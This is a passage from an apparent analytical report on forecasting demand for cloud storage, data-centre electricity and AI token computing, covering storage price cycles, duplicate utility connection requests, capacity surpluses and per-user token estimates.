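At the average disk price in 2015, storing one copy of 75 terabytes took about $3,800 worth of disks, while storing the average user's data took 27 cents' worth. A personal subscription cost $70 a year. Heavy users are also a more lasting problem in storage than on a mobile network, because uploaded data takes up space until the user deletes it, while a month of heavy downloading may be followed by a light one.

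Microsoft replaced the unlimited plan with a limit of one terabyte, almost 190 times what the average user stored. Multiplying the number of accounts by the space each is allowed would have far overestimated the storage needed. Providers can sell far more space than they install, as long as most customers leave most of theirs empty.

Amazon followed in June 2017, when it replaced its $60-a-year unlimited plan with one terabyte at the same price. Unlike Microsoft, it did not publish figures for heavy users.

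Until June 2021, Google Photos stored unlimited photos for free if users let Google compress them. New photos then began to count towards the 15 gigabytes included with each Google account. Google said it made the change to keep up with growing demand. It reported that people uploaded 28 billion photos and videos a week, but estimated that over 80% of users had enough free space for about three more years. Most people affected were ordinary users with small accounts, so heavy users were not the only reason Google ended unlimited free storage.

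Google also ended unlimited storage in its main business plan when it renamed its office software Workspace in 2020. In 2021 it told schools and universities that, from July 2022, the users at each institution would have to share 100 terabytes, with more for institutions that paid. Google said that use was very uneven between and within institutions.

Use per account depends partly on price, as it did for mobile data. Under an unlimited plan, storing another terabyte costs the customer nothing. Once the plan has a limit, a customer who reaches it has to pay more, delete data or move it elsewhere. Figures from unlimited plans are therefore a poor basis for forecasting how much people will store when extra storage costs them money.

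### From glut to shortage

Storage sales have fluctuated much more than the amount of data people keep. The table uses shipment and average price figures from Lauhoff et al.

| Year | Disk shipped (exabytes) | Disk price ($ per terabyte) | Flash shipped (exabytes) | Flash price ($ per terabyte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,190 | 19 | 439 | 129 |
| 2021 | 1,418 | 20 | 598 | 115 |
| 2022 | 1,233 | 16 | 631 | 95 |
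| 2023 | 830 | 16 | 779 | 50 |
| 2024 | 1,230 | 16 | 867 | 75 |
| 2025 | 1,645 | 15 | 1,000 | 66–70 |

Cloud companies bought heavily during the pandemic, then spent much of 2022 and 2023 using up the drives they had in stock. Disk shipments fell by 41% in two years, and disk makers' revenue fell by about half. Flash makers kept shipping more, but the price of flash more than halved, so their revenue also fell, from $69 billion to $39 billion.

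A cloud company that cuts its stock of drives can order less even when its customers are storing more. Suppose it installs 100 exabytes of drives in one year and 130 in the next, and keeps half a year's supply in stock. In the second year it orders 145, including 15 to raise its stock from 50 to 65. If it installs another 130 in the third year but cuts its stock to a quarter of a year's supply, it takes 32.5 from stock and orders only 97.5. Orders fall by about a third, although the company installs as much capacity as the year before.

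Replacement makes orders even more volatile. If disks last five years, 1,190 of the 1,645 exabytes shipped in 2025 replaced disks bought in 2020, and only 455 added capacity. A customer that keeps its old disks for another year can postpone most of its purchases and still store more data.

Demand then recovered faster than supply. Disk shipments doubled between 2023 and 2025. In November 2025, IDC (2025) expected demand for disk capacity to stay above supply into 2026 and linked this to AI data centre construction. IDC's *Worldwide Hard Disk Drive 4Q25 Preliminary Shipment Results* (2026) also mentions the general growth of cloud services and customers replacing old drives with larger ones, so AI was not the only cause.

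The average disk price for 2025 does not indicate a shortage, but by June 2026 DSHR's Blog described disk prices as skyrocketing and reported that AI was driving up the cost of flash too. Memory chips were already becoming more expensive in 2025. ITCandor found that revenue from disks, flash and computers' working memory rose by 22% in the year to September 2025, while the capacity shipped rose by only 6%, so revenue per terabyte rose by 15%. A shift towards more expensive types of memory could explain part of that increase.

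Even tape shipments became erratic, falling 9% in 2025 and then rising in the first quarter of 2026 to 57% above their level a year earlier, according to StorageReview's *LTO Tape Shipments Up 57% in Q1 2026*.

It is not yet clear how much extra data AI will lead people to keep. In a 2026 IDC survey, 82% of 714 respondents whose organisations use generative AI expected it to increase the amount of data they had. But IDC notes that people don't keep much of what generative AI produces, and that AI can reduce storage by replacing raw video or long documents with something smaller. Logs of what AI agents do may matter more, especially where the law requires companies to keep them.

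IDC now expects installed capacity to double by 2030, to more than 26 zettabytes. That is about 19% growth a year, almost the same rate it predicted in 2021. Capacity has grown about 12% a year since then, by IDC's own figures. In June 2025, before the shortage became severe, IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* described storage growth as marked by "uncertainty and restraint".

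### What cloud companies disclose

Demand for cloud storage is poorly documented compared with demand for electricity or mobile data. The large providers don't regularly publish how much data they hold, how many copies they keep or how full their disks are. Storage shipments are the best substitute, but they include drives in home computers and, for flash, the chips in phones and memory cards. Shipments also depend on when customers buy storage, which can be long before or after they need it.

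The figures that companies occasionally publish suggest that personal accounts are a small part of the total. In 2020 Google said that people were adding 4.3 million gigabytes a day across its email, file storage and photo services. That is 1.6 exabytes a year, and even three copies of it would fill only 0.4% of the disk capacity manufacturers shipped that year. Google's services had well over a billion users, yet a forecaster who perfectly predicted the number of users and the use per account would have learned very little about how many disks the world would buy.

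## From forecast to construction: duplicate requests, lead times and leftover capacity

A cloud company that buys too many disks can order fewer the next year, but an electricity company has to commit to power stations and lines years before it knows which customers will come. Many of its largest new customers are data centres, and several electricity companies may be preparing for the same data centre.

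### Counting the same data centre twice

A developer that wants electricity for a data centre applies to the local utility. The utility adds the application to its connection queue, the list of customers waiting for the utility to study and approve their link to the grid. Utilities also use the queue to forecast demand. If a developer asks for 100 megawatts in 2030, the utility may count some or all of that in its forecast for 2030.

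Applying to a utility usually costs little, so developers apply to several and withdraw from those that respond slowly or quote a high price. A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centres under construction, according to London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025).

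Discounting each request doesn't fix the double counting if utilities can't see each other's queues. Suppose a developer needs one 300-megawatt site and applies to four utilities. Each utility thinks the project has a 50% chance of coming and adds 150 megawatts to its forecast. Together they plan for 600 megawatts, twice what the developer will use. A weight of 25% would have given the correct total, but no utility could have known that from its own queue.

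AEP Ohio had 30 gigawatts of requests in its queue (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts). In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved terms that make data centres pay for 85% of the energy they request for 12 years, even if they don't use it. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the queue then fell to 13 gigawatts. The 17-gigawatt drop roughly equals the capacity of all Oregon's power plants, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Some of the withdrawn requests were probably duplicates or speculation. Others may have been real projects that moved to a state with easier terms, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the queue was false.

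AEP Ohio counts only customers that have signed agreements, so a shorter queue doesn't always mean a lower forecast. Georgia Power instead estimates the chance that each project will locate in its territory, arrive on time and use as much power as it requested. It then simulates thousands of outcomes and takes the median. Even so, its expected additions fell by 6 gigawatts between the second and third quarters of 2025 as projects dropped out. Utilities have very little history for estimating these probabilities.

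Data centres that do get built often use less power than they requested. The Californian utility PG&E found that their peak demand averaged about 67% of the rated figure. Bessasparis and colleagues examined meter data from another large utility and found that fewer than half of its data centres had an average load above 80% of their own peak. Planners often assume an average load of 90% or more of the request, which would be at least 90 megawatts for a 100-megawatt request. If the peak is 67 megawatts and the average load is 80% of that, the data centre uses an average of 54 megawatts, and a 90-megawatt forecast is about 1.7 times the actual average. Mills made a similar mistake in 1999 by treating the rated power of computers as the power they actually used.

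### How much growth utilities now expect

Every year American utilities and grid operators file forecasts of peak demand with the federal energy regulator, FERC. Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, added them up for the consultancy Grid Strategies. In 2022 the forecasters expected the national summer peak to grow by 24 gigawatts over five years. The figure rose to 38 gigawatts in 2023, 64 in 2024 and 166 in 2025. The growth forecast in 2025 equals about a fifth of that year's peak, and data centres account for roughly 90 gigawatts of it.

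Wilson and colleagues think the data-centre figure is about 25 gigawatts too high. One investment bank had used expected chip shipments to project 65 gigawatts of new data-centre demand by 2030, and a database of individual projects listed about 60 gigawatts due to open before 2029. Wilson told Latitude Media that utilities used to base their forecasts mainly on customer numbers and economic growth, and are still working out how to model large new customers.

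The Berkeley laboratory's forecast supports the lower figure. If data centres' electricity use grows by the same percentage each year, from 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 to the laboratory's main forecast of 649 in 2030, it will rise by about 414 terawatt-hours after 2025. That increase equals an average demand of 47 gigawatts, or a peak of 59 if average demand is 80% of the peak. But the laboratory and the bank both start from chip shipments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

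Utilities also expect total electricity use to grow by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030. The EIA expects growth of only about 2% in both 2026 and 2027 (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). If the EIA is right, use would have to grow by 8.2% a year, about as fast as in the 1950s, for the following three years to reach the utilities' figure for 2030.

PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves 13 states and the District of Columbia. In January 2026 it cut its forecast of the summer peak by 2.6 gigawatts for 2026 and 4.4 gigawatts for 2028, as reported in Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory*. Stricter vetting of data centres and new assumptions about the economy and electric vehicles both lowered the forecast. But PJM also raised its forecast of growth over ten years from 3.1% to 3.6%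 a year, according to Utility Dive. It now expects a peak of about 222 gigawatts in 2036.

PJM has no connection queue of its own for customers and depends on what utilities submit. For the forecast due in January 2027, PJM required utilities to ask their large customers about duplicate requests, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). PJM also requires firm commitments, such as a signed contract, before it treats demand in the next few years as firm.

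Utilities in the region have since lowered their forecasts for large customers. PJM had planned a backstop purchase of 6,800 megawatts of generating capacity for data centres, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think it could buy as little as 630 megawatts, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. Forecasts revised within one year may therefore cut the purchase by over 90%.

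PJM also holds auctions in which it pays power plant owners to keep their plants available in a future year. A higher demand forecast makes PJM buy more capacity and usually raises the price. State ratepayer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor want it to postpone the December 2026 auction until it takes data centres out of the forecast. They argue that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

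The only comparison so far between PJM's data-centre forecasts and actual demand, however, shows a small underestimate. PJM (2026) published forecast and measured data-centre demand at the July 2025 peak. In the four zones with measurements, the January 2025 forecast was about 7.6 gigawatts and actual demand was 8.2, a forecast ratio of 0.93. But the forecast was made only six months ahead, when nearly all the data centres were already running or close to it. The result is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of PJM's forecast for 2030, by which time it expects data centres to add as much as 30 gigawatts of demand.

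### Power plants take longer than data centres

A large gas-fired power station takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten. The most recent American nuclear expansion took nearly two decades. Data centres typically take two or three years, and some developers want to finish large ones in six to nine months.

Equipment shortages have widened the gap. In 2025 the wait for a 200-megawatt Siemens gas turbine was three years, and large transformers took three years on average and sometimes five. The chief executive of NextEra Energy, one of the largest American power producers, said anyone turning to gas would have to wait until 2030 or later.

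Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports an insurance broker's estimate that data centres' demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. Data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, so growth of 19% would add less than 0.9% of the national total. A grid that grows by 2% could supply that in principle. But new data centres cluster in a few regions, where the power plants and lines may both lack spare capacity.

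A difference in lead times can produce surplus capacity even when demand never falls. Suppose a utility's customers need 1,000 megawatts and their demand has been growing by 20% a year. Power stations take four years to build and data centres take one, so the utility has to order capacity three years before its customers commit. Growth then drops to 5%, but the utility has already ordered enough capacity for three more years of 20% growth.

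| Year | Capacity (megawatts) | Demand (megawatts) | Idle (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,050 | 150 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 1,103 | 337 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 1,158 | 570 |

After three years a third of the capacity is idle. If the utility orders nothing more and growth stays at 5%, demand takes another eight years to catch up. With only one year of capacity on order, the surplus would have peaked at 150 megawatts and disappeared in under four years. The same delay causes a shortage when growth speeds up. If demand had grown by 35% a year, the utility would have been 732 megawatts short in year 3.

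Cancelling the orders would reduce the surplus, but the utility first has to recognise that growth has slowed permanently. In the first year the difference is only 150 megawatts, which a mild summer or a few late openings could explain. The utility may have spent much of the money before it is sure that the slowdown will last.

### Who gains from a high forecast

Many earlier forecasters stood to gain from high demand. Cisco and Ericsson sold network equipment, storage makers sponsored IDC's studies, and Mills wrote for an offshoot of a coal association. But Ericsson's mobile forecasts and IDC's forecasts of data creation were too low. A forecaster's interests are a good reason to check the inputs, but they aren't enough to tell whether the forecast is too high or too low.

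Most American utilities that own their power plants have a financial interest in building more. Regulators let them charge customers for the cost of approved investments plus a return for shareholders. NextEra's chief executive put the cost of a new gas plant at $2,400 a kilowatt in 2025, up from $785 for one built in 2022. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt plant would cost $2.4 billion. If shareholders provided half the money and the regulator allowed a 10% return on it, shareholders would earn about $120 million in the first year.

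If the expected demand never arrives, the other customers may pay for the plant. Suppose a utility sells 10 terawatt-hours a year and has fixed costs of $1 billion, or 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. It adds $300 million a year of fixed costs to supply a data centre that will use 4 terawatt-hours. Fixed costs per kilowatt-hour fall to 9.3 cents if the data centre opens and rise to 13 cents if it doesn't. Georgia Power has warned its regulator that rates could rise in this way.

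London Economics International argues that the errors in data-centre forecasts all make them too high. Developers submit duplicate requests, utilities have little reason to be sceptical, and most requests involve no large financial commitment. Local opposition and equipment shortages also delay projects. Utilities have some reason for caution because regulators can refuse to let them recover the cost of an imprudent investment, but the consultancy thinks most of the risk falls on customers.

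The consultancy also compared the forecasts with the supply of chips. It added up the lower data-centre forecasts for areas covering 77% of American generating capacity and got 57 gigawatts of growth from 2025 to 2030. It then estimated that the world's chip factories could make enough AI chips in those years to use 63 gigawatts. To meet the forecasts, the United States would need 90% of those AI chips, although it buys less than half of the world's chips.

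This calculation's weak point is its assumption that AI chip production will grow by 10.7% a year. That is faster than the chip industry's past growth of 6.1%, but AI chips have been a small and quickly growing part of the industry. The Berkeley laboratory estimates that the electricity used by American GPU servers grew by about 65% a year from 2017 to 2023, and its forecast for 2030, based on chip shipments, implies about as much growth as the 57 gigawatts does. The chip comparison is therefore poor evidence that 57 gigawatts is impossible, and the evidence of duplicate requests is much better.

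The Southern Environmental Law Center, which has challenged a permit for gas turbines at an AI data centre, commissioned the report, so the case for upward bias also has a sponsor with a stake in the outcome. Wilson and colleagues are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because they argue for a larger grid and still think the utilities' figure is too high.

### Is a shortage worse than a surplus?

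Utilities must serve their customers, and they can argue that a shortage costs more than a surplus. If a megawatt of shortage costs three times as much as a megawatt of surplus, the cheapest plan is to build enough capacity to have a 75% chance of meeting demand. Three out of four such plans will end up with spare capacity, even if the forecasts are unbiased.

A shortage costs more than idle capacity only if it leads to enough hours of power cuts. At a purchase price of $2,400 a kilowatt, with yearly financing and upkeep at 10% of that price, each idle kilowatt of gas capacity costs $240 a year. If customers lose $10 for each kilowatt-hour they don't receive, an extra kilowatt pays for itself only if it prevents at least 24 hours of cuts a year.

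PJM plans for power cuts on no more than about one day in ten years. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that cuts would occur on more than 13 days a year in the worst case of a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. If those cuts averaged two hours, they would justify the extra plant. PJM's auction for 2028/2029 fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement (EconoTimes, 2026), so PJM's concern about shortages is reasonable. But the requirement depends on the demand forecast.

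A utility can also make a new data centre wait, or connect it on condition that it cuts its use at peak times. If this is possible, a shortage costs the developer money through delay but doesn't cause a blackout, and the delay may cost far less than a blackout would. Some data centres can switch to their own generators or move work elsewhere to reduce their demand on the grid, although pollution rules often limit diesel generators to a few hundred hours a year.

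Safety margins can also accumulate without anyone noticing. If a developer, a utility and a grid operator each add 15% to the figure they receive, the final figure is 52% above the original estimate. It is better to forecast the most likely demand and add one margin openly at the end.

### What happens to the surplus

The cost of building too early depends on how long the equipment lasts. London Economics International estimates that a gas plant lasts 30 to 40 years, transmission equipment 30 and a data centre about 15. Companies assume much shorter lives for servers. In their annual reports for 2024, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because of faster progress in AI, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of some of its servers to five and a half years.

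The last column below assumes that each asset loses the same amount of value every year.

| Asset | Life (years) | Value lost if demand arrives three years late |
|---|---|---|
| Gas power station | 30–40 | 8–10% |
| Transmission equipment | 30 | 10% |
| Data centre | about 15 | 20% |
| AI server | 5–6 | 50–60% |

Companies estimate the useful lives of their servers for accounting purposes, and a longer estimate raises reported profit. Resale and rental prices for old chips would be a better test of how long they stay useful. Progress in efficiency gives a rough idea of how fast chips fall behind. If efficiency at full speed doubles every 2.6 years, as Koomey and colleagues report, a five-year-old chip uses almost four times as much electricity as a new one for the same calculation.

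An old chip may still be worth running. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and draws one kilowatt, including cooling. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, it uses about $700 of electricity a year, so its owner will keep renting it out at any price that covers about 8 cents an hour for electricity, plus staff and maintenance. Surplus chips would therefore mostly lower the price of computing rather than sit idle. Bandwidth prices fell in much the same way after the telecoms crash. But an owner whose data centre can't get more electricity has a strong reason to replace old chips, because new ones do nearly four times as much work with the same power.

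New equipment worked with the fibre already in the ground, so technical progress did not make that fibre obsolete. But owners also needed fewer fibres as the equipment improved, so they left most of them unlit and reused some of the ducts. In an AI bust, the longest-lasting assets would probably be the buildings, their grid connections and any power stations built for them. A new owner who found the location suitable could later fill the buildings with newer chips.

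An unfinished power station is worth much less than a finished one. The abandoned Washington reactors, for example, never produced electricity. The owner of a finished plant can sell its electricity to other buyers or wait for demand to grow. If demand grows 3% a year, a 20% surplus disappears in about six years. When demand is flat, as it was in America for about 15 years after the mid-2000s, the surplus lasts until old plants close.

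A surplus of chips can clear faster because chips wear out or become outdated sooner. If a company has 25% more chips than it needs and retires a fifth of them each year, it can clear the surplus by buying none for a year. In practice this takes longer, because most AI chips are new and not yet due for retirement. Such a pause would also badly hurt chip makers, as a similar pause in orders hurt disk makers in 2022 and 2023.

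### Deposits, minimum payments and smaller steps

The simplest way to discourage duplicate requests is to make applying expensive. A developer that has to put down a large deposit at each of four utilities has a reason to choose one early. Utilities can also use the deposits to cover some of the cost if a project fails.

Minimum payments, often called take-or-pay terms, apply after the customer signs a contract. London Economics International found that utilities set these minimums for large customers at 50 to 85% of the capacity reserved. Under an 85% minimum, a data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 pays for 85. The minimum discourages customers from reserving more than they need. Commitments ranged from one year to as long as 30 years in some proposals.

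Even strict terms cover only part of the risk. AEP Ohio's customers commit to paying for 85% of their contracted capacity for 12 years. A power station built for them might last 30 years, so the guarantee covers 0.85 × 12 ÷ 30, or 34%, of what it could supply over its life. The guarantee also gives little protection if the customer can't pay or a court cancels the contract, as happened with the Washington reactors. Developers typically sign only after the utility has told them the cost and date of connection, so minimum payments do little to deter early, speculative requests.

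Some data-centre companies are building their own power plants. Wilson and colleagues report that only 9% of the planned data centres in one database include on-site generation, but these make up a third of the planned capacity. When a company builds its own plant, it takes on much of the risk of surplus capacity that the utility's customers would otherwise bear. This may not protect customers if the company also wants a full grid connection as backup, because the utility then has to build for demand it will rarely serve.

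Building in stages limits how much anyone can lose. A utility could prepare a site for four generating units but order only two, then order the others when customers sign contracts. Smaller steps may cost more per megawatt, though, and a transmission line has to be built whole. Telecoms companies did something similar when they lit their fibres a few at a time. In late 2026 PJM proposed studying requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A faster review would let both sides commit later, when they know more.

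Planners can also test an investment against several futures. The Bulletin suggests that if seven of nine scenarios require a new power plant, building it might be a safe bet, and the utility can then prepare for the other two. But this doesn't mean the plant has a 78% chance of being needed, because somebody chose which scenarios to include. The Berkeley laboratory's 2016 scenarios, for example, all left out the rise of AI.

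## Forecasting AI computing demand from users and tokens

Some forecasters estimate the need for AI data centres from the work people will give to AI models, instead of from utilities' queues or chip orders. Their results differ enormously, mostly because they assume different amounts of use per user. Someone who chats with an AI model uses thousands of tokens a day, but a programmer can use tens of millions by handing work to AI agents, which carry out many steps without waiting for a person.

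### If every software engineer used AI heavily

Epoch AI's estimate from May 2026 covers only software engineers, who are among the heaviest users. Its low end assumes that the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI daily each match Meta's staff at a million output tokens a day, which comes to 163 million a second. Its high end comes from reports that Apple lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, if each output token comes with 25 input tokens. With 86,400 seconds in a day, that gives:

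*14.1 million × 25 million ÷ 86,400 = 4.1 billion tokens a second*

Epoch AI rounds these to 200 million and 4 billion. The high figure is a spending limit for some engineers at one rich company, not a measurement of use. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days a year, they would spend about $1.06 trillion a year. *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary of research by the analysis firm Exponential View, forecasts that the whole generative AI industry will earn $175 billion in 2026.

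On the supply side, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold in 72-chip racks by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. To answer a request, a rack first processes the whole input at once, and the speed of its calculations limits this step. It then writes the output one token at a time. Memory speed limits this second step because the rack has to read the model and its stored notes on the request from memory for every token. Many users can share one reading of the model, so requests cost much less to serve in large groups.

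For requests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, the time to serve a group of users, in milliseconds, is roughly the larger of these two:

*calculation: 1.5 × users*

*memory: 869 + 0.5 × users*

With 100 users, memory limits the rack to about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, the two times are equal and output levels off at 667,000 tokens a second. With 25,000 input tokens per request, the rack reaches that point at only 130 users.

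Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and found that the chips reached only about 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Adjusting for this cut its estimate for one type of rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. All the racks together could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for the short requests, 6 billion for requests with 25,000 input tokens, and 500 million for requests with 128,000.

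Epoch AI concluded that the chips would struggle to meet the engineers' demand if requests were very long, but its estimate of that demand assumed medium-length requests. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion input and output tokens in a month, or about 24 million per employee per day. Epoch AI divided this daily figure by 26 to get the output, which implies 25 input tokens for each output token. If there are 128 input tokens for each output token, the same total contains only a fifth as much output. The table recalculates demand for each request length. Its last column assumes that an input token takes the same amount of computing on average at every length.

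| Input tokens per 1,000 output | Chips could supply (output tokens a second) | Engineers at Meta's rate | Engineers at Apple's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 430 million (2%) | 7.5 billion (37%) |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 150 million (2%) | 4.1 billion (68%) |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 30 million (6%) | 1.1 billion (220%) |

At Meta's rate, the world's engineers would need no more than 6% of these chips, however long their requests were. Demand would exceed supply only if everyone spent Apple's limit on very long requests.

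Two other simplifications make supply look too small. Epoch AI counted only these racks, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and it treated each request as new, although an agent often sends much the same input again and the provider can reuse earlier work. But supply may also look too large, because companies need chips to train models too, and Epoch AI guesses that leading models such as GPT-5.5 are significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. Demand is also uncertain, since estimates of the number of engineers range from 20 to 50 million and the share who use AI daily comes from a mid-2025 survey. If 50 million engineers all used AI daily, demand would be 3.5 times as high.

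### Whether demand is outgrowing supply

Epoch AI expected the capacity of the world's chips to grow 3.4-fold a year. Its two measures of demand, the tokens Google processes and Exponential View's estimate for all providers, had each grown about tenfold in a year. If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year.

Google's later figures show slower growth. Google (2025) reports that customers who paid for direct access to its models used 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they used nearly 32 billion a minute a year later. That is 4.6-fold growth, compared with the 52-fold growth that *Google's 52x AI Growth* (Tunguz, 2026) reported for the year to late 2025. If demand grows 4.6-fold a year, the ratio of demand to supply rises by only about a third each year.

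Some smaller companies grew faster. Kindig (2026) reports in *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts* that Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, went from processing 10 trillion tokens a day in October 2025 to 40 trillion in July 2026. Volume at OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, grew fivefold in six months. Either company may have taken customers from competitors, so the whole market could have grown more slowly.

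Epoch AI predicted that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models. Computing did become scarce. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss. But Anthropic was also cutting its prices, which reduced its revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's stock-market filing. The shortage therefore raised Anthropic's costs but did not stop its prices from falling.

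### A forecast that borrowed from mobile data

In September 2024, Azhar, Candelon and colleagues used a per-user forecast in *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* to argue that there would be no lasting shortage of AI computing. They deliberately chose high figures for demand and moderate ones for supply, and estimated that using AI models would take only about 34% of the available AI computing in 2028.

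The forecasters assumed that 20% of small and medium-sized businesses, 30% of large ones and 20% of government bodies would use generative AI substantially by 2028. Each employee would start at 10,000 tokens a day, or about four short exchanges. Each would also have an agent doing one job a day, which would take 500,000 tokens in 2025. They expected use to grow 60% a year because mobile data had grown at about that rate from 2012 to 2022. At that rate, each agent would use about 2 million tokens a day in 2028.

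To convert tokens into computing, they used the size of the models. A model has parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and producing a token takes about two calculations for each parameter in use. Azhar and colleagues assumed that agents would use about 3 trillion parameters per token:

*2 million tokens × 2 × 3 trillion = 12 million trillion calculations per employee a day*

The assumption about tokens already looks low for heavy users, since Meta's employees used about 12 times as many in 2026. But Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion parameters for each token, about a hundredth of the 3 trillion in the forecast. If Meta's employees ran their 24 million tokens through it, they would need only about an eighth of the computing in the forecast. A model eight times as large would need about the same computing as the forecast. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, so it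 is hard to say whether the forecast is further off on tokens or on model size. It is also uncertain whether 20 to 30% of the world's businesses will use AI as heavily as Meta.

The forecasters could not find a good basis for estimating consumer demand. They set it at 15% of institutional demand because Microsoft's Office revenue from consumers was about 15% of that from businesses. But revenue is a poor guide to the use of a service that most consumers get free.

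### AI work measured in workdays

Another method is based on how much human work AI will do rather than on the number of users. One such forecast from 2026 multiplied the number of workdays by the tokens needed for each one and by the price of those tokens. It then estimated how much of that spending would go to electricity.

The forecaster first assumed about 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million, or $700. A reader then pointed to examples of analysts using Claude Opus 4.7 to build financial models, charts and similar products. Eight hours of such work cost roughly $7 to $30 in tokens, at an average price of about $1 per million. Based on this one source, the forecaster cut the central assumptions to about 10 million tokens and $1 per million, which lowered the estimated cost of a workday 70-fold, to $10.

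The price fell because agents take in far more tokens than they produce, and providers charge much less for input they have processed before. The token count was estimated by dividing the cost of the work by the average price. If the true price was $2 instead of $1, the work took half as many tokens but cost the same. The cost of a workday is therefore more reliable than either the token count or the price.

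The full model used slightly higher central values of 12 million tokens and $1.40 per million. It assumed that providers spend 60% of revenue on running the models, that electricity is 12% of that spending, and that it costs 6 cents a kilowatt-hour:

*12 × $1.40 × 0.60 × 0.12 ÷ $0.06 = 20 kilowatt-hours per workday*

This comes to about 5,000 terawatt-hours, or 15% of the world's electricity use, for AI work equal to that of a billion people each working 250 days a year. The original $700 would have given 210,000 terawatt-hours, more than six times what the world uses. The revision therefore changed the implied electricity demand from impossible to very high but conceivable.

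The new data are still narrow. People probably give AI the tasks that are easiest to split up and check, and harder work could take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens a day. Failed attempts also use tokens, so if people accept only half of what the agents produce, each accepted piece of work takes twice the tokens of a single attempt.

Another difficulty is that not all tokens produce useful work. Meta's employees each used about 34 million tokens per working day, assuming 21 working days a month. If a day's work takes 12 million tokens, each employee would be getting almost three extra days of work from AI every day. Perhaps some are, but a great many of the tokens probably produce nothing useful. Analysys Mason (2026), a consulting firm, says the link between tokens and correct output is indirect at best and that some tokens are wasted.

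### Forecasts that were too low

The largest known error in a token forecast was an underestimate. In 2023 the consulting firm Tirias Research reportedly forecast that the world would produce 20 trillion tokens in 2024. Kindig reports that Tirias later put the actual number at 667 trillion, which gives a forecast ratio of 0.03. An error of a factor of 33 is very large for a forecast made only the year before.

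Some of the gap could come from a change in what Tirias counted. Kindig describes the forecast as token output and the later figure as token usage. If the 667 trillion includes eight input tokens for every output token, only 74 trillion were output, and the ratio is 0.27. Either way, the forecast was too low. Google alone processed 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, and at that rate it would have passed 20 trillion in just over two months if input tokens are counted.

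Tirias also forecast that the world would spend more than $76 billion on servers for generative AI and their running costs by 2028, according to a copy of the forecast reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The firm expected the processing workload to grow 50-fold while hardware improved fourfold. But Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. At that rate, it would spend about $40 billion a year, more than half of the worldwide total Tirias forecast for 2028, though Anthropic's figure includes training.

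In mid-2025 Tirias raised its forecast to 76.9 quadrillion tokens a year by 2030 (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). A year later Kindig estimated that the world was already using 135 quadrillion a year. Kindig's firm sells advice on AI stocks and so benefits from strong demand, but Google's own count also suggests that use is growing faster than Tirias forecast. In May 2026 Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 38 quadrillion a year, which is half of Tirias's forecast for 2030.

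Kindig also cites an executive at the computer maker Dell, who said in October 2025 that the company had expected 1 quadrillion tokens by 2028 and now expected 57 quadrillion. The executive did not specify a period in the quoted remarks. Kindig treats the figures as yearly totals, which would mean that the world passed the higher one two years early. If the 57 quadrillion is a monthly figure, it is five times Kindig's estimate of the world's monthly use in mid-2026, and the forecast can't be checked until 2028.

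Kindig's last example is weaker. Anthropic planned to grow tenfold in 2026, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at a rate that would have meant 80-fold growth over a full year. Growth then slowed, with quarterly revenue rising 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. That is nearly ninefold growth with two months to go, so the plan looks about right. Scaling one exceptional quarter up to a year repeats the mistake people made with Internet traffic in 1995 and 1996.

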